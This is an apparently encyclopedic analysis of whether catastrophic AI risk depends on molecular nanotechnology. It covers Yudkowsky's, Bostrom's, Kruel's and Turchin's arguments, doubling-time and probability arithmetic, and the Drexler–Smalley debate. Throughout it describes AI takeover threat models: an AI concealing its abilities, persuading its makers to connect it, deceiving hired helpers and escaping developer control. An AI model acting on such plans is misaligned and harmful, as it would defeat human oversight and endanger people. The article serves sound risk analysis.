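# Superintelligence and nanotechnology: whether catastrophic AI risk depends on physical manufacturing

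## Superintelligence, molecular nanotechnology and the question between them

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including research and planning. Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical kind of manufacturing in which machines build products by placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions. Writers on the dangers of AI have often linked the two. In the best-known scenarios of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a superhuman AI designs molecular machines that copy themselves, and so no longer needs people. Critics such as Alexander Kruel reply that without those machines the AI stays confined to computers that people own, power and repair, so the danger shrinks or disappears.

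Superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology are separate ideas, and a person can take one seriously without the other. In *The Future of Humanity*, a 2009 survey of humanity's prospects, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists them as separate dangers and makes neither a condition of the other. He includes nanotechnology because it might yield weapons more destructive than thermonuclear bombs, and superintelligent machines because their actions could determine what happens to humanity.

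### What a superintelligence is, and what it runs on

Discussions of superintelligence usually start with a 1965 definition by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Bostrom (2014) quotes in full in *Superintelligence*. Good called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that, because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human ability far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention humans need make, he added, but only if it were docile enough to tell them how to control it. People sometimes omit this condition when they repeat the passage.

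Designing a machine is intellectual work, but building one also takes physical work, and Good does not address this difference in his argument. If the "better machine" is a program, an AI can run it on the same computer as soon as the code is finished, but if it is a chip, somebody has to manufacture and install it. Much of the disagreement about nanotechnology arises because people have different kinds of machine in mind.

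Bostrom's definitions are close to Good's. His 2014 book defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain that matters. His earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), requires it to beat the best human brains in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. That definition excludes companies and the scientific community, since they are not intellects and do badly at things any person can do, such as holding a conversation in real time. Bostrom also left open what hardware the intellect runs on, which could be one digital computer, a network of them, or even cultured brain tissue. Neither he nor Good required a robot body or a factory, so a superintelligence could run on a rented server and have no way of moving physical objects.

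Training a current AI system produces a set of model weights, a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the AI. Those computers are racks of specialised silicon chips in data centres, which draw electricity from a grid and need constant cooling. People run the power stations, fix the pumps, replace failed parts and make the new ones in some of the most complex factories on Earth. Bostrom put the price of a modern chip factory at over $2 billion in 1998, and the most advanced ones now cost many times that. Someone can send the weights over a network in hours, but not the building, the grid connection or the chip factory.

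### What molecular nanotechnology is

In a 1959 talk, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1960) proposed making very small things in stages. An operator's levers would drive mechanical hands at one-quarter scale, those hands would make tools and more hands at one-sixteenth scale, and so on, with engineers restoring the equipment's precision at every step. Each set would make ten smaller sets, so the number of hands would grow as their size fell. Feynman wanted a billion tiny factories drilling and stamping at once, and he calculated that a billion lathes at 1/4,000 of normal size would use less than 2 per cent of the material in one ordinary lathe. He also warned that small parts would cling together through molecular attraction, so that a nut would not drop off its bolt.

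Feynman's final step was to arrange individual atoms, except in chemically unstable patterns. He saw no law of physics against it, and he was encouraged by living cells, which are tiny and active and manufacture many substances. But his small hands do not copy themselves, and an operator controls them at every scale.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced self-copying machines to this debate. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, he proposed in 1981 that machines could hold molecules in position to control where they react, and in 1986 he used the name "assembler" for a device that could bond atoms into virtually any stable pattern. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, describes the 1986 design at length. It is a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring in molecules for energy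 and parts, a reader converts bumps on a polymer tape into arm movements, and the arm adds about a million atoms a second to the workpiece. Drexler allowed a billion atoms for the complete system, including its tape, chemical processors and small computer. At that speed, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) turned the sketch into a technical analysis. Its central process is mechanosynthesis, the making of chemical bonds by mechanically bringing reactive molecules together at a chosen spot. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react where they happen to meet. In mechanosynthesis, a tool presses against a surface, adds or removes one or a few atoms, withdraws, reloads and returns. Freitas and Merkle describe the 1992 design as a machine of about one kilogram that takes in small organic molecules and joins them into progressively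 larger blocks over ten stages, delivering a product of about one kilogram after roughly an hour. The machine could also make a second machine in that hour if it could make every one of its own components. This is a demanding condition, since making most of them would not be enough.

Later proponents moved away from microscopic replicators and towards such desktop machines, or "nanofactories". The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes one built from diamondoid, the stiff, diamond-like carbon structure that most designs assume. It would need natural gas, propane or acetylene as feedstock, plus electricity and cooling. The group, which formed around Freitas and Merkle, began with the far smaller goal of demonstrating controlled diamond mechanosynthesis once in a laboratory. Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued publicly about whether the larger machines are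 possible at all.

People use the word "nanotechnology" for many things that already exist, but none of them is molecular nanotechnology. Ordinary nanomaterials, such as the mineral particles in sunscreen or the carbon nanotubes in composites, are made in bulk, without machines that position individual atoms. The material alone is a poor way to identify molecular nanotechnology. The Nanofactory Collaboration counts both carbon nanotubes and plain diamond as diamondoid, and it points out that manufacturers can already grow large diamonds from vapour for around $100 a carat, though nobody can build a diamond gearbox atom by atom.

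Chip-making is still what Drexler, in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a reissue of his 1986 book, calls bulk technology, which handles atoms "in unruly herds", even though the features on a chip are now only tens of atoms across. A chip factory projects patterns of light onto a wafer, then etches and coats the whole surface. The impurity atoms that make a transistor work land more or less at random inside the regions meant for them. Feynman had wished for a solid with each impurity atom in its assigned place.

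Biotechnology is harder to separate from molecular nanotechnology. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, adds amino acids one at a time by following instructions in a strand of RNA, and Freitas and Merkle compare the control signals for an assembler arm to that strand. Cells also copy themselves. But cells work in water with long, flexible chains that fold into shape, while Drexler's machines would hold stiff parts in place. The Nanofactory Collaboration accepts that people might one day build molecular factories out of DNA, other biological molecules or whole organisms, but holds that these could not make products with anything like diamondoid's strength, stiffness or tolerance of heat. Bacteria prove that microscopic self-copying is possible without proving that a diamondoid assembler is, a distinction that is easy to lose in an argument about AI.

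### Self-replication and the arithmetic of doubling

A self-replicator is a machine, an organism or a set of factories that can make a complete copy of itself from available materials and energy. It need not be small, and no single part has to be able to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle describe a "unit growth" model in which specialised devices that cannot replicate themselves individually can together make every device in the system. Mines, smelters, chip plants and robots would qualify if between them they made all their own parts and needed no human labour. A replicator also need not carry its own instructions. Freitas and Merkle discuss a "broadcast architecture" in which the replicator receives its control signals from outside, so copying would stop when the signals stopped.

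Replicators are alarming, or useful, because of their doubling time, the time a growing stock takes to double. A stock that starts at mass *m* and doubles every *T* hours has a mass of *m* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* hours. To grow from one picogram (a trillionth of a gram, roughly the mass of a bacterium) to one tonne, a stock must increase by a factor of 10^18. This takes about 60 doublings, whatever the replicator is made of, since 2^60 is about 1.15 × 10^18.

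| Doubling time | A candidate for that speed | Time for 60 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | Drexler's assembler of 1986, as designed | about 17 hours |
| 1 hour | The desktop machine of 1992, if it could make all its parts | 2.5 days |
| 1 day | Fast-breeding insects | 2 months |
| 1 year | A hypothetical industry of robots and factories | 60 years |

Most of the growth comes at the end. After 30 of the 60 hours, the replicators that copy themselves every hour weigh about a milligram in total and could easily go unnoticed. They add half a tonne in the last hour.

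The row for insects is based on an argument from the online discussion *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*. A participant cites animals, "big and small", as proof that a nearly self-contained industrial base can double in one to three days on air and low-grade feed. This is about right for small insects but exaggerates the speed for large animals such as cattle, which take years. Still, fast physical replication exists in nature and does not depend on Drexler's designs.

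The last row needs a separate correction, because no robot industry would begin at a picogram. Growth from a thousand tonnes of machinery to a billion tonnes takes only 20 doublings, or 20 years at one doubling a year. The time needed therefore depends heavily on the size of the starting stock as well as the doubling time.

Human economies have doubling times too. Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer societies, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, the economy would double about every two weeks. Bostrom puts little weight on this extrapolation, which rests on only three data points.

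No physical stock keeps doubling forever. If nothing held them back, replicators that had reached a tonne by doubling every hour would outweigh the Earth about three days later. But they would run out of feedstock, since Drexler's first replicator floats in a bottle that holds a finite supply of chemicals. Their demand for power would double along with their numbers, and so would their waste heat, which would have to be removed before it damaged them. Even expansion into space would not sustain exponential growth, as Bostrom observes about computing power, because a civilisation limited by the speed of light can expand its territory no faster than the cube of the elapsed time. A short doubling time makes a replicator reach its limits sooner but does not raise them.

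### Five questions that often pass for one

People who call an AI without nanotechnology "stuck in a computer" may mean different things. The participant quoted above holds that any reliable self-replication without humans is a grave risk, and that some tactical details depend on whether an AI can make self-replicating computing hardware in a closet or has to build mines, factories and ships. Judging these claims requires working out what an AI could do without its own manufacturing.

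1. Can it improve itself? An AI might get better through better algorithms on the chips it already has, or through more and better chips. Only new chips call for manufacturing, and companies already make those for their own reasons.

2. Can it copy itself? Duplicating a file of weights takes no factory. Running the duplicate takes suitable chips that nobody switches off, so the number of working copies depends on how many such chips exist and who controls them. Software that spreads in this way multiplies information and adds nothing to the stock of hardware.

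3. Can it take power or kill? Takeover here means control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. Human beings have seized whole states with soldiers, money and telephones that other people supplied, so owning the means of production is plainly not always necessary. Killing is a different feat from ruling, and may be an easier one.

4. Can it outlast the people who maintain it? That takes self-sufficiency, the ability to power, repair and replace its hardware with no human labour. A ruler whose subjects keep working does not need it. An AI that had killed the staff of every power station would need it almost at once.

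5. Can it build new hardware? Molecular machines are the fastest proposed answer, but ordinary robots in ordinary factories are another. How long people would have to notice and interfere depends largely on the doubling time.

The answers could differ widely for a single AI. It might be able to rewrite its own software, spread to thousands of machines and control a government, yet still fail within months if technicians stopped coming to work. Or it might run a fully automated chip industry while remaining under firm human control. A proof that Drexler's machines cannot work would matter a great deal to whether an AI could build hardware and outlast people, because it would rule out the quickest route to both, but it would not make software any harder to copy.

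## The argument that the danger runs through nanotechnology

Yudkowsky and Kruel draw opposite conclusions about AI risk, but both assume that molecular machines would quickly free an AI from its dependence on people. Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires that the machines be possible and within the AI's reach, and Kruel's also requires that there be no other good way for an AI to become dangerous.

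### From protein design to molecular machines in a week

Yudkowsky (2006) set out the standard form of the alarming version in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). He argues that a program that thought a million times faster than a person would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week, but would spend nearly all of that time waiting if it had to rely on people to act. He therefore expects it to look for "rapid infrastructure", a means of changing the physical world quickly and on a large scale.

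In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI first learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design new ones for chosen jobs. It orders the matching DNA from commercial laboratories and gets one person to combine the products by paying, threatening or deceiving them. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside. This machine builds a better one, and the process repeats until the AI has self-replicating molecular nanotechnology. He guessed that this might take about a week after the AI solved protein folding.

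Most of the difficulty lies in the design work and in getting from a crude machine to a good one. Laboratories already sold DNA by post in 2006, and finding one person among billions who could be bribed or deceived would not take superhuman ability. But nobody had designed a molecular machine that could build better molecular machines, and a week leaves almost no time for the experiments engineers normally need to find out why a design has failed.

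Yudkowsky chose molecular nanotechnology because its basic operations are fast and its parts are atoms, which are precise and plentiful, so replicators could multiply without waiting for a supplier. He wrote that an AI with such machines could rearrange matter directly and would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic coercion, though he did not call those methods impossible.

He was also fairly open about how much of this was guesswork. He wrote that he might find a better way himself if he had thousands of years to think. He expected an AI to combine its abilities as a hacker combines several small flaws in a computer system, and to try another path whenever one closed. More than once he referred to molecular nanotechnology "or" some other rapid infrastructure. He also had a methodological reason for assuming the worst: "Absolute power is a conservative engineering assumption". An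 AI that would hurt people if it had unlimited power has a faulty design, whether or not it ever gets that power. This advice to designers would stand even if Drexler's machines turned out to be impossible.

In the chapter, the AI becomes superhuman before it builds anything, and then uses nanotechnology to act on the world. Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump in intelligence was likely, either because the AI rewrote its own code or because investors impressed by a prototype bought it far more computers. He noted that humans have brains only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and took this as a hint that software matters more than hardware.

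### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a longer sequence that ends with the same machines. In the pre-criticality phase, human programmers do most of the work improving a "seed AI". The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are. This leads to Good's intelligence explosion, which leaves the AI superhuman at strategy, persuasion, hacking and technological research. In the covert preparation phase, the AI works out a long-term plan, conceals its abilities and aims, and gathers resources. If its makers have cut it off from the internet, it might persuade them to connect it. The overt implementation phase starts once the AI is strong enough to stop hiding.

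Bostrom introduces molecular machines mainly for the last phase, and the first two do not need them. The last phase might open with a sudden strike by a weapon that the AI has already spread in secret. A self-replicating weapon, whether biological or nanotechnological, would suit such a strike because a microscopic stock could grow until it covered the planet. Bostrom also considers an AI that captures political processes, manipulates financial markets or hacks into human-made weapons, but he remarks that these methods might be needlessly slow compared with machines that work at molecular speed.

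All four phases are therefore still possible without nanotechnology, but the covert phase becomes harder. An AI can hide a microscopic stock of replicators far more easily than a drone factory, and a slow campaign of political manipulation gives more people more chances to notice it. Bostrom offers real alternatives, but he does not show that they would work as reliably as nanotechnology.

### From an example to an afterthought

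By 2022 Yudkowsky was explicitly presenting nanotechnology as an example. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists many reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. He claims that a sufficiently capable AI with any "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" would have little trouble becoming overwhelmingly powerful and independent of human infrastructure. He illustrates this with nanotechnology because people have analysed it in some detail, and because what they found physically attainable seems to him enough to make the point. The scenario is much like his 2006 one, with mail-order DNA and an unwitting helper. It ends with "diamondoid bacteria", replicators that live on sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

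Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model" of how such an AI would kill people. A bridge example that he used for another purpose in his 2006 draft helps to explain the phrase. An engineer can certify that a bridge will carry at least 30 tons without knowing the exact load at which it would collapse. Similarly, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence could do at least this much, and a cleverer plan that no human had thought of would only strengthen his case.

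If diamondoid replicators cannot exist, however, Yudkowsky's lower bound on what an AI could do is false, and he would have to defend his general claim with another example or with none. The lower bound is also easily confused with a claim about what an AI would choose to do. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Yudkowsky offers the scenario as a lower bound, but introduces it as some people's answer to the question of which method an attacker would choose to be absolutely sure of killing everyone. A person can reject that answer and still think that an AI would find some way to win.

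*AGI Ruin* also mentions dangers that involve no molecular machines. One is an AI that gets onto the internet without permission and builds something smarter than itself on the computers it can hack. Another is an AI that has any two-way contact with people and can treat them as "manipulable machinery". Yudkowsky does not explain there how hacked computers or manipulated people would lead to human extinction.

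*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes more of the intermediate steps. It uses a story to illustrate them, in which a fictional AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, acquires money and computers, and works through people who often do not know they are serving an AI. Sable cannot yet run its own industry, so it has to keep human society going. An engineered disease then kills many people and makes the survivors dependent on AI for medicine and labour, and robots take over more of the work. Molecular machines appear near the end of the story, after Sable has become much more intelligent.

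Nanotechnology is the AI's first major use of power in the 2006 scenario, but in the 2025 story it comes near the end, after people have already lost control. If molecular machines were chemically impossible, Sable would have to complete its takeover with ordinary robots. That might take much longer, but the people still alive would not regain control.

The slower route depends on a long run of successful deceptions and on robots good enough to take over the work, and it gives people years rather than days to react. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the story as a forecast. Yudkowsky had already drawn a comparison with chess in the 2006 draft, where he could not predict a stronger player's moves but could predict that the stronger player would win. The comparison is fair up to a point, but chess players start with equal forces, while an AI that has no machines of its own starts with almost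 none.

### Kruel's case that an AI without nanotechnology is stuck

This poor starting position is the subject of the sceptical version. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Kruel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, called the absence of advanced nanotechnology an "immense blow" to the possibility of explosive self-improvement and to "risks from AI in general". His argument has four premises:

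1. Fast self-improvement needs new hardware. If an AI cannot obtain more resources, its existing intelligence has to be enough, by itself, to raise it to a vastly superhuman level. Kruel doubts that it would be.

2. New hardware needs the whole economy. An AI cannot produce computing hardware without the industry of the entire world behind it. It would have to do something like buying shares in chip manufacturers and getting them to make more or better processors.

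3. An AI cannot commandeer the economy unseen. People would ask questions and grow suspicious, and Kruel thinks that managing a whole world of irrational humans without alarming any of them would take a "brain the size of the moon".

4. An AI cannot trick people into building an assembler. Manufacturers depend on one another too closely for anyone to order a high-end chip factory on false pretences, let alone a molecular assembler.

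Together, these premises imply that the AI needs more hardware to become much more intelligent, but would already have to be much more intelligent to get it. With nanotechnology, the AI could make its own computers without asking anyone, which is why Kruel attaches so much importance to the absence of that technology.

Yudkowsky's AI avoids this problem by first becoming highly intelligent on computers that people have already given it. The two men therefore disagree most sharply over premise 1. If better algorithms can take an AI far enough, it will already be highly intelligent when it has to deal with suspicious humans and complicated supply chains, and Kruel's other premises will matter much less. If they cannot, the AI will be unable to design the first protein machine, and the 2006 scenario will never start.

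Premise 2 holds for making chips but holds less well for using them. Most of the machines an AI might want for its next improvement already exist, and it could rent them or break into them. This doesn't settle how many it could get or how long it could keep them.

Premise 3 assumes that an AI must take over the economy secretly to benefit from it. But without any conspiracy, an AI that earned money could pay for computing power through a company, and its developers might buy more anyway to make their product more capable. Kruel's objection is much stronger against an AI that needs something nobody would willingly supply, such as its own army.

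Kruel's premise 4 addresses a different plan from Yudkowsky's. It assumes that people construct an assembler and give the AI access to it. In Yudkowsky's 2006 scenario, people only synthesise and mix biological molecules, which then carry out the construction themselves. Getting the chemistry to work is a bigger obstacle to that plan than people becoming suspicious.

Kruel's conclusion also goes further than his premises, which concern explosive self-improvement. To reach a conclusion about "risks from AI in general", he also has to assume that an AI which improves slowly is not very dangerous. He gives this assumption some support elsewhere in the post, where he argues that people might learn from small mistakes if AI developed gradually. That is a reason for hope, but people would have to notice the mistakes and still be able to correct them.

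Kruel mostly writes in terms of difficulty and does not say that an AI without nanotechnology would be harmless. He also has other reasons for scepticism, which would remain even if a working assembler existed. He suspects that intelligence may run into diminishing returns, because new discoveries owe a lot to luck. He thinks most AI designs would have no drive to expand without limit, and he saw no good grounds for putting the probability of an intelligence explosion comfortably above 1%.

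Academic critics have made the underlying point more generally. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technological artefacts. They argue that human intelligence has changed little over history while techne has grown, and that an AI would need a great deal of techne to threaten anyone.

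Yudkowsky used the same history to argue the opposite. He wrote in 2006 that human brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago, and he mocked the idea that intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees". Human intelligence did produce guns, but it took thousands of years and many mines and workshops. The two sides disagree about how much of this delay came from slow thinking, which an AI could avoid, and how much from slow digging, smelting and testing, which it might not.

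Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, observes that a superintelligence with no connection to the outside world poses no threat. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim in *AGI Ruin*, which applies only to an AI with some channel of influence. The practical dispute is about how much an AI could do through a narrow channel. An AI that can only exchange messages cannot do physical work itself, but it may be able to hire people to do it.

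### What the machines would supply

In these arguments, "nanotechnology" stands for several different advantages, some of which an AI might be able to get without nanotechnology. Alexey Turchin, a writer on catastrophic risks, distinguishes five in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* (2023), on which the table is based.

| Advantage | With nanotechnology | Without it |
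|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Nobody detects the preparations | People see the factories and attack them before the AI has finished |
| A sudden strike | Everyone dies at once | Survivors have time to retaliate |
| Independence from humans | The machines run without human labour | The AI still needs the electrical grid and a few vulnerable data centres |
| Quick construction | Weeks for the DNA, then days for the first replication | The first AI loses much of its head start |
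| More computing power | Molecular computers outperform chips | Rival AIs soon become equally intelligent |

Kruel and Yudkowsky emphasise different rows. Kruel focuses mostly on computing power and construction speed, because he is asking how an AI could improve itself. The scenario in *AGI Ruin* is about secrecy, suddenness and independence, and its AI is already intelligent enough. This difference helps explain why each can find the other's argument irrelevant. Turchin notices the same ambiguity. He lists greater computing power as a route to superintelligence, but adds that the AI must already be mildly superintelligent to design the first machines.

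He thinks few substitutes would supply all five advantages, but he names two possible exceptions. One is a world in which every household already owns a robot that an AI could turn against its owners. The other is biotechnology that lets an AI program living organisms. He counts this as a form of nanotechnology, and it could not run the AI's own computations.

But an AI may not need all five. An AI whose rivals are years behind can manage without better computers, and one protected by a government has less need to hide. Turchin also sketches a slower route in which an AI first gains control of one country and builds ordinary robots there. His central requirement, "human-independent robotic infrastructure", applies only if the AI means both to kill everyone and to rule afterwards.

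The list is also useful to defenders, who could try to take away each advantage. Turchin suggests, for example, shutting down DNA synthesis laboratories or developing ways to detect hostile nanotechnology. Closing the laboratories would obstruct the scenarios of 2006 and 2022 but would do little against an AI building robots under the protection of a state.

### Sufficient, necessary and a lower bound

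The debate involves three different claims about nanotechnology. The first is that it is *sufficient* for takeover, so an AI that had it could take over, whatever else it lacked. The second is that it is *necessary*, so an AI without it could not take over. The third is that it provides a *lower bound*, so a superintelligence could do at least as much as the AI in the nanotechnology scenario, perhaps by some other means.

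| Work | Claim about nanotechnology |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2006 draft | Sufficient; other rapid infrastructure would also do |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Sufficient, and probably faster than political, financial or military routes |
| *AGI Ruin* | A lower bound |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 book | Not necessary for humans to lose control; appears late in the story |
| Kruel | Close to necessary for explosive self-improvement; without it, all AI risk is much smaller |
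| Turchin | The best means of killing everyone and ruling afterwards, but not a necessary one |

None of these writers claims that nanotechnology is strictly necessary for an AI to cause a catastrophe, though Kruel comes closest. Proof that the machines were impossible would affect their arguments differently. The claim that nanotechnology is sufficient would remain true but have no practical importance, and the lower bound would fail. Kruel argues from the absence of advanced nanotechnology without trying to show that an AI could never create it, so the proof would support his assumption.

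Kruel anticipated the reply that an AI without nanotechnology might use something nobody has thought of yet. "But what, magic?" he asked. Yudkowsky had used the word "magic" himself in 2006, when he compared people facing a superintelligence to a wolf that cannot understand how a gun works. The comparison gives a reason to expect surprises. But if someone's confidence in the danger never falls when an example fails, the examples were not supporting it. Losing nanotechnology, the best-developed example, should lower that confidence by an amount that depends on how likely the other routes already were.

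### How much of the risk would disappear

To use invented numbers, suppose an AI that seeks power has a 10% chance of succeeding through nanotechnology and, independently, a 30% chance of succeeding by all other routes together. It fails only if every route fails, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so its total chance of success is 37%. Without nanotechnology, that chance would be 30%, which reduces the risk by about a fifth.

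If the other routes instead have only a 2% chance of success, the total chance is 1 − (0.9 × 0.98), or 11.8%. Without nanotechnology it drops to 2%, which removes more than four-fifths of the risk. "Immense blow" fits this second fall but not the first.

In general, if nanotechnology succeeds with probability *a* and the other routes with probability *b*, the total probability is *a* + *b* − *ab*, and removing nanotechnology lowers it by *a*(1 − *b*). The reduction is similar in the two examples, at 7 and 9.8 percentage points. The examples differ mainly in the remaining risk, which depends on *b*, and the chemistry of diamondoid provides very little evidence about *b*.

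All these figures assume that an AI that seeks power exists. Someone who thinks the chance of that is only one in five would multiply them all by 0.2, which lowers the first pair of totals to 7.4% and 6%. The share of the risk that disappears without nanotechnology would stay the same.

The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Skill at planning, deception and science would help an AI on almost every route, so an AI that could succeed with nanotechnology might well have succeeded without it. In the extreme case where nanotechnology works only for AIs that would have succeeded anyway, the first total is 30% and removing nanotechnology does not change it. If the routes never worked for the same AI, the total would be 40% and removing nanotechnology would lower it by 10 percentage points.

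The 30% might also fall if nanotechnology were ruled out. It could include plans in which an AI gains power through politics and then relies on molecular machines to replace its human workers. Without those machines, the AI would have to use robots or keep the workers, and some of those plans would fail.

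## Whether self-replicating molecular machines can be built

Whether nanotechnology belongs in such a calculation depends on three claims that people often conflate: that diamondoid replicators are possible, that machines made of protein or DNA could be a first step towards them, and that altered living organisms are already dangerous self-replicators. A person can accept any of these claims and reject the others, and the strength of the evidence for them varies widely.

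### Stiff parts, reactive tips and very few mistakes

Heat makes every part of a small machine jiggle. A tool held by a support of stiffness *κ* typically strays from its proper position by √(*kT*/*κ*), where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a tool on a support with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. If the support is a hundred times less stiff, the tool strays by 0.2 nanometres and will often react with the wrong atom. Drexler chose diamondoid largely because it is stiff.

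The tool has a reactive tip, a small molecule carrying the one or two atoms it will add to the workpiece. The tip has to bond with the workpiece on contact, so it would also bond with almost any stray molecule that reached it. Most designs therefore put the process in a near-perfect vacuum, though the Nanofactory Collaboration does not rule out an inert fluid.

Mistakes have to be extremely rare. If a wrong reaction requires an extra energy *E*, the chance that heat will supply it is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). For an *E* of 0.9 electronvolts, about a quarter of the energy of an ordinary carbon–carbon bond, that chance is about one in 10^15 at room temperature. Very low error rates are therefore physically possible, provided that the designer can find reactions whose unwanted alternatives all require at least that much extra energy.

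If a machine takes *n* steps to build, with a chance *p* of error at each step, it has probability (1 − *p*)^*n* of being perfect. The assembler Drexler described in 1986 has a billion atoms. If a builder placed them one at a time and made one mistake per million atoms, it would essentially never produce a perfect copy. At one mistake per billion, about 37% of copies would be perfect, and at one per trillion, 99.9%. A builder could work with a higher error rate by tolerating some flaws and throwing out bad parts, but would first have to detect the flaws.

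A single tip is also far too slow. Smalley calculated in 2001 that a machine placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of material. The Nanofactory Collaboration proposes millions of tiny assembly lines working in parallel, with spares so that one breakdown does not stop the others. One of its example products, a medical robot about a thousandth of a millimetre across, would contain tens of thousands of components and many billions of atoms.

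A self-replicating machine must build its own assembly lines, so its tips must be able to make more tips. In 2007 the group finished a computational study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tips that could, in theory, build diamond, graphene and all nine tips. A replicator would also have to make and assemble its own motors, bearings, pumps and controls.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow carbon molecules called buckyballs, thought the scheme impossible. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he pointed out that a chemical reaction involves some five to fifteen atoms near the reaction site, all moving together. He argued that a machine would need many manipulators to control them fully, and that the manipulators, being made of atoms, would not fit in a space about a nanometre wide. He called this the "fat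 fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom that bonds to a manipulator firmly enough to travel with it may not detach at the right moment.

Drexler and several colleagues replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. A tool only has to bring a reactive molecule to the right spot at the right angle, because the bonds within the molecule and the workpiece hold the other atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes already work this way. A ribosome doesn't grip each atom separately, yet it builds proteins with great precision.

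Drexler and Smalley resumed the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he said that enzymes need water and that nobody can make a silicon crystal or a piece of steel that way. Drexler answered that his machines would contain neither enzymes nor water, and that he had cited ribosomes only to show that positioning molecules works. Smalley still held that pushing two molecules together would not make them react as intended unless something very like an enzyme guided them.

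Drexler had the stronger argument about "fat fingers," because ribosomes refute the claim that machines made of atoms cannot assemble molecules precisely. But ribosomes work in water, with flexible chains and about twenty standard building blocks, so they are weak evidence that a dry, rigid tip can build diamond. Only calculations and experiments on diamond or a similar material could settle that.

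The US National Research Council reached much the same position in its 2006 review of the federal nanotechnology programme. According to passages the Nanofactory Collaboration quotes, the review committee thought self-assembling molecules would suffice for simple materials but probably not for complex products. It found that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of more elaborate "bottom-up" systems, and it knew of no experiments that would support such a prediction. It recommended experiments and did not call these systems impossible. This encouraged proponents, though the committee had also said, in effect, that twenty years of theory had not shown such systems were feasible.

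Researchers have used computer simulations to study the sticky-finger problem more precisely. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, describes one such study, of a tip that places a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The pair bonds to the surface readily, but the operator then has to pull the tip away against an energy barrier of about 5 electronvolts, and it takes less energy for the pair to come away with the tip than to stay behind. In the simulations, a tip containing germanium failed four times out of five, and one containing silicon failed every time. A later study concluded that the germanium tip would work every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

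### What experimenters have done

A scanning probe microscope moves a fine tip over a surface, detects single atoms through a tiny electric current or force, and can also push them around. Researchers at IBM used one to write the company's initials in xenon atoms on nickel, and published the work in 1990. Since then, most experimenters have slid atoms sideways across a surface. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) explains that picking an atom up and putting it down is harder, because touching the surface tends to rearrange the end of the tip.

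Experimenters have found some ways around this. In 2008 a team led by Yoshiaki Sugimoto swapped atoms between tip and surface, writing patterns of silicon into a layer of tin while the tip kept renewing itself. The method depends on a chance match between silicon and tin and does not transfer readily to other elements. In 2017 two groups moved single hydrogen atoms from a tip onto chosen silicon atoms by mechanical contact, which gives builders a way to correct mistakes. Alonso Perez and colleagues had tried this and failed.

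Diamond has been much harder to work with. The physicist Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, a co-author of that 2026 review, criticised Drexler's ideas in 2004 and then agreed to test them in the laboratory. He told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond from 2008 and got only a few blurred images. An operator working on silicon can often restore a degraded tip with a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface, but on diamond the operator had to take the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces were also hard to prepare.

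Moriarty's group switched to silicon, where it used mechanical force to tip pairs of surface atoms from one position to another. But in hundreds of attempts on the surface's natural arrangement, the group never tipped one pair without disturbing a neighbour.

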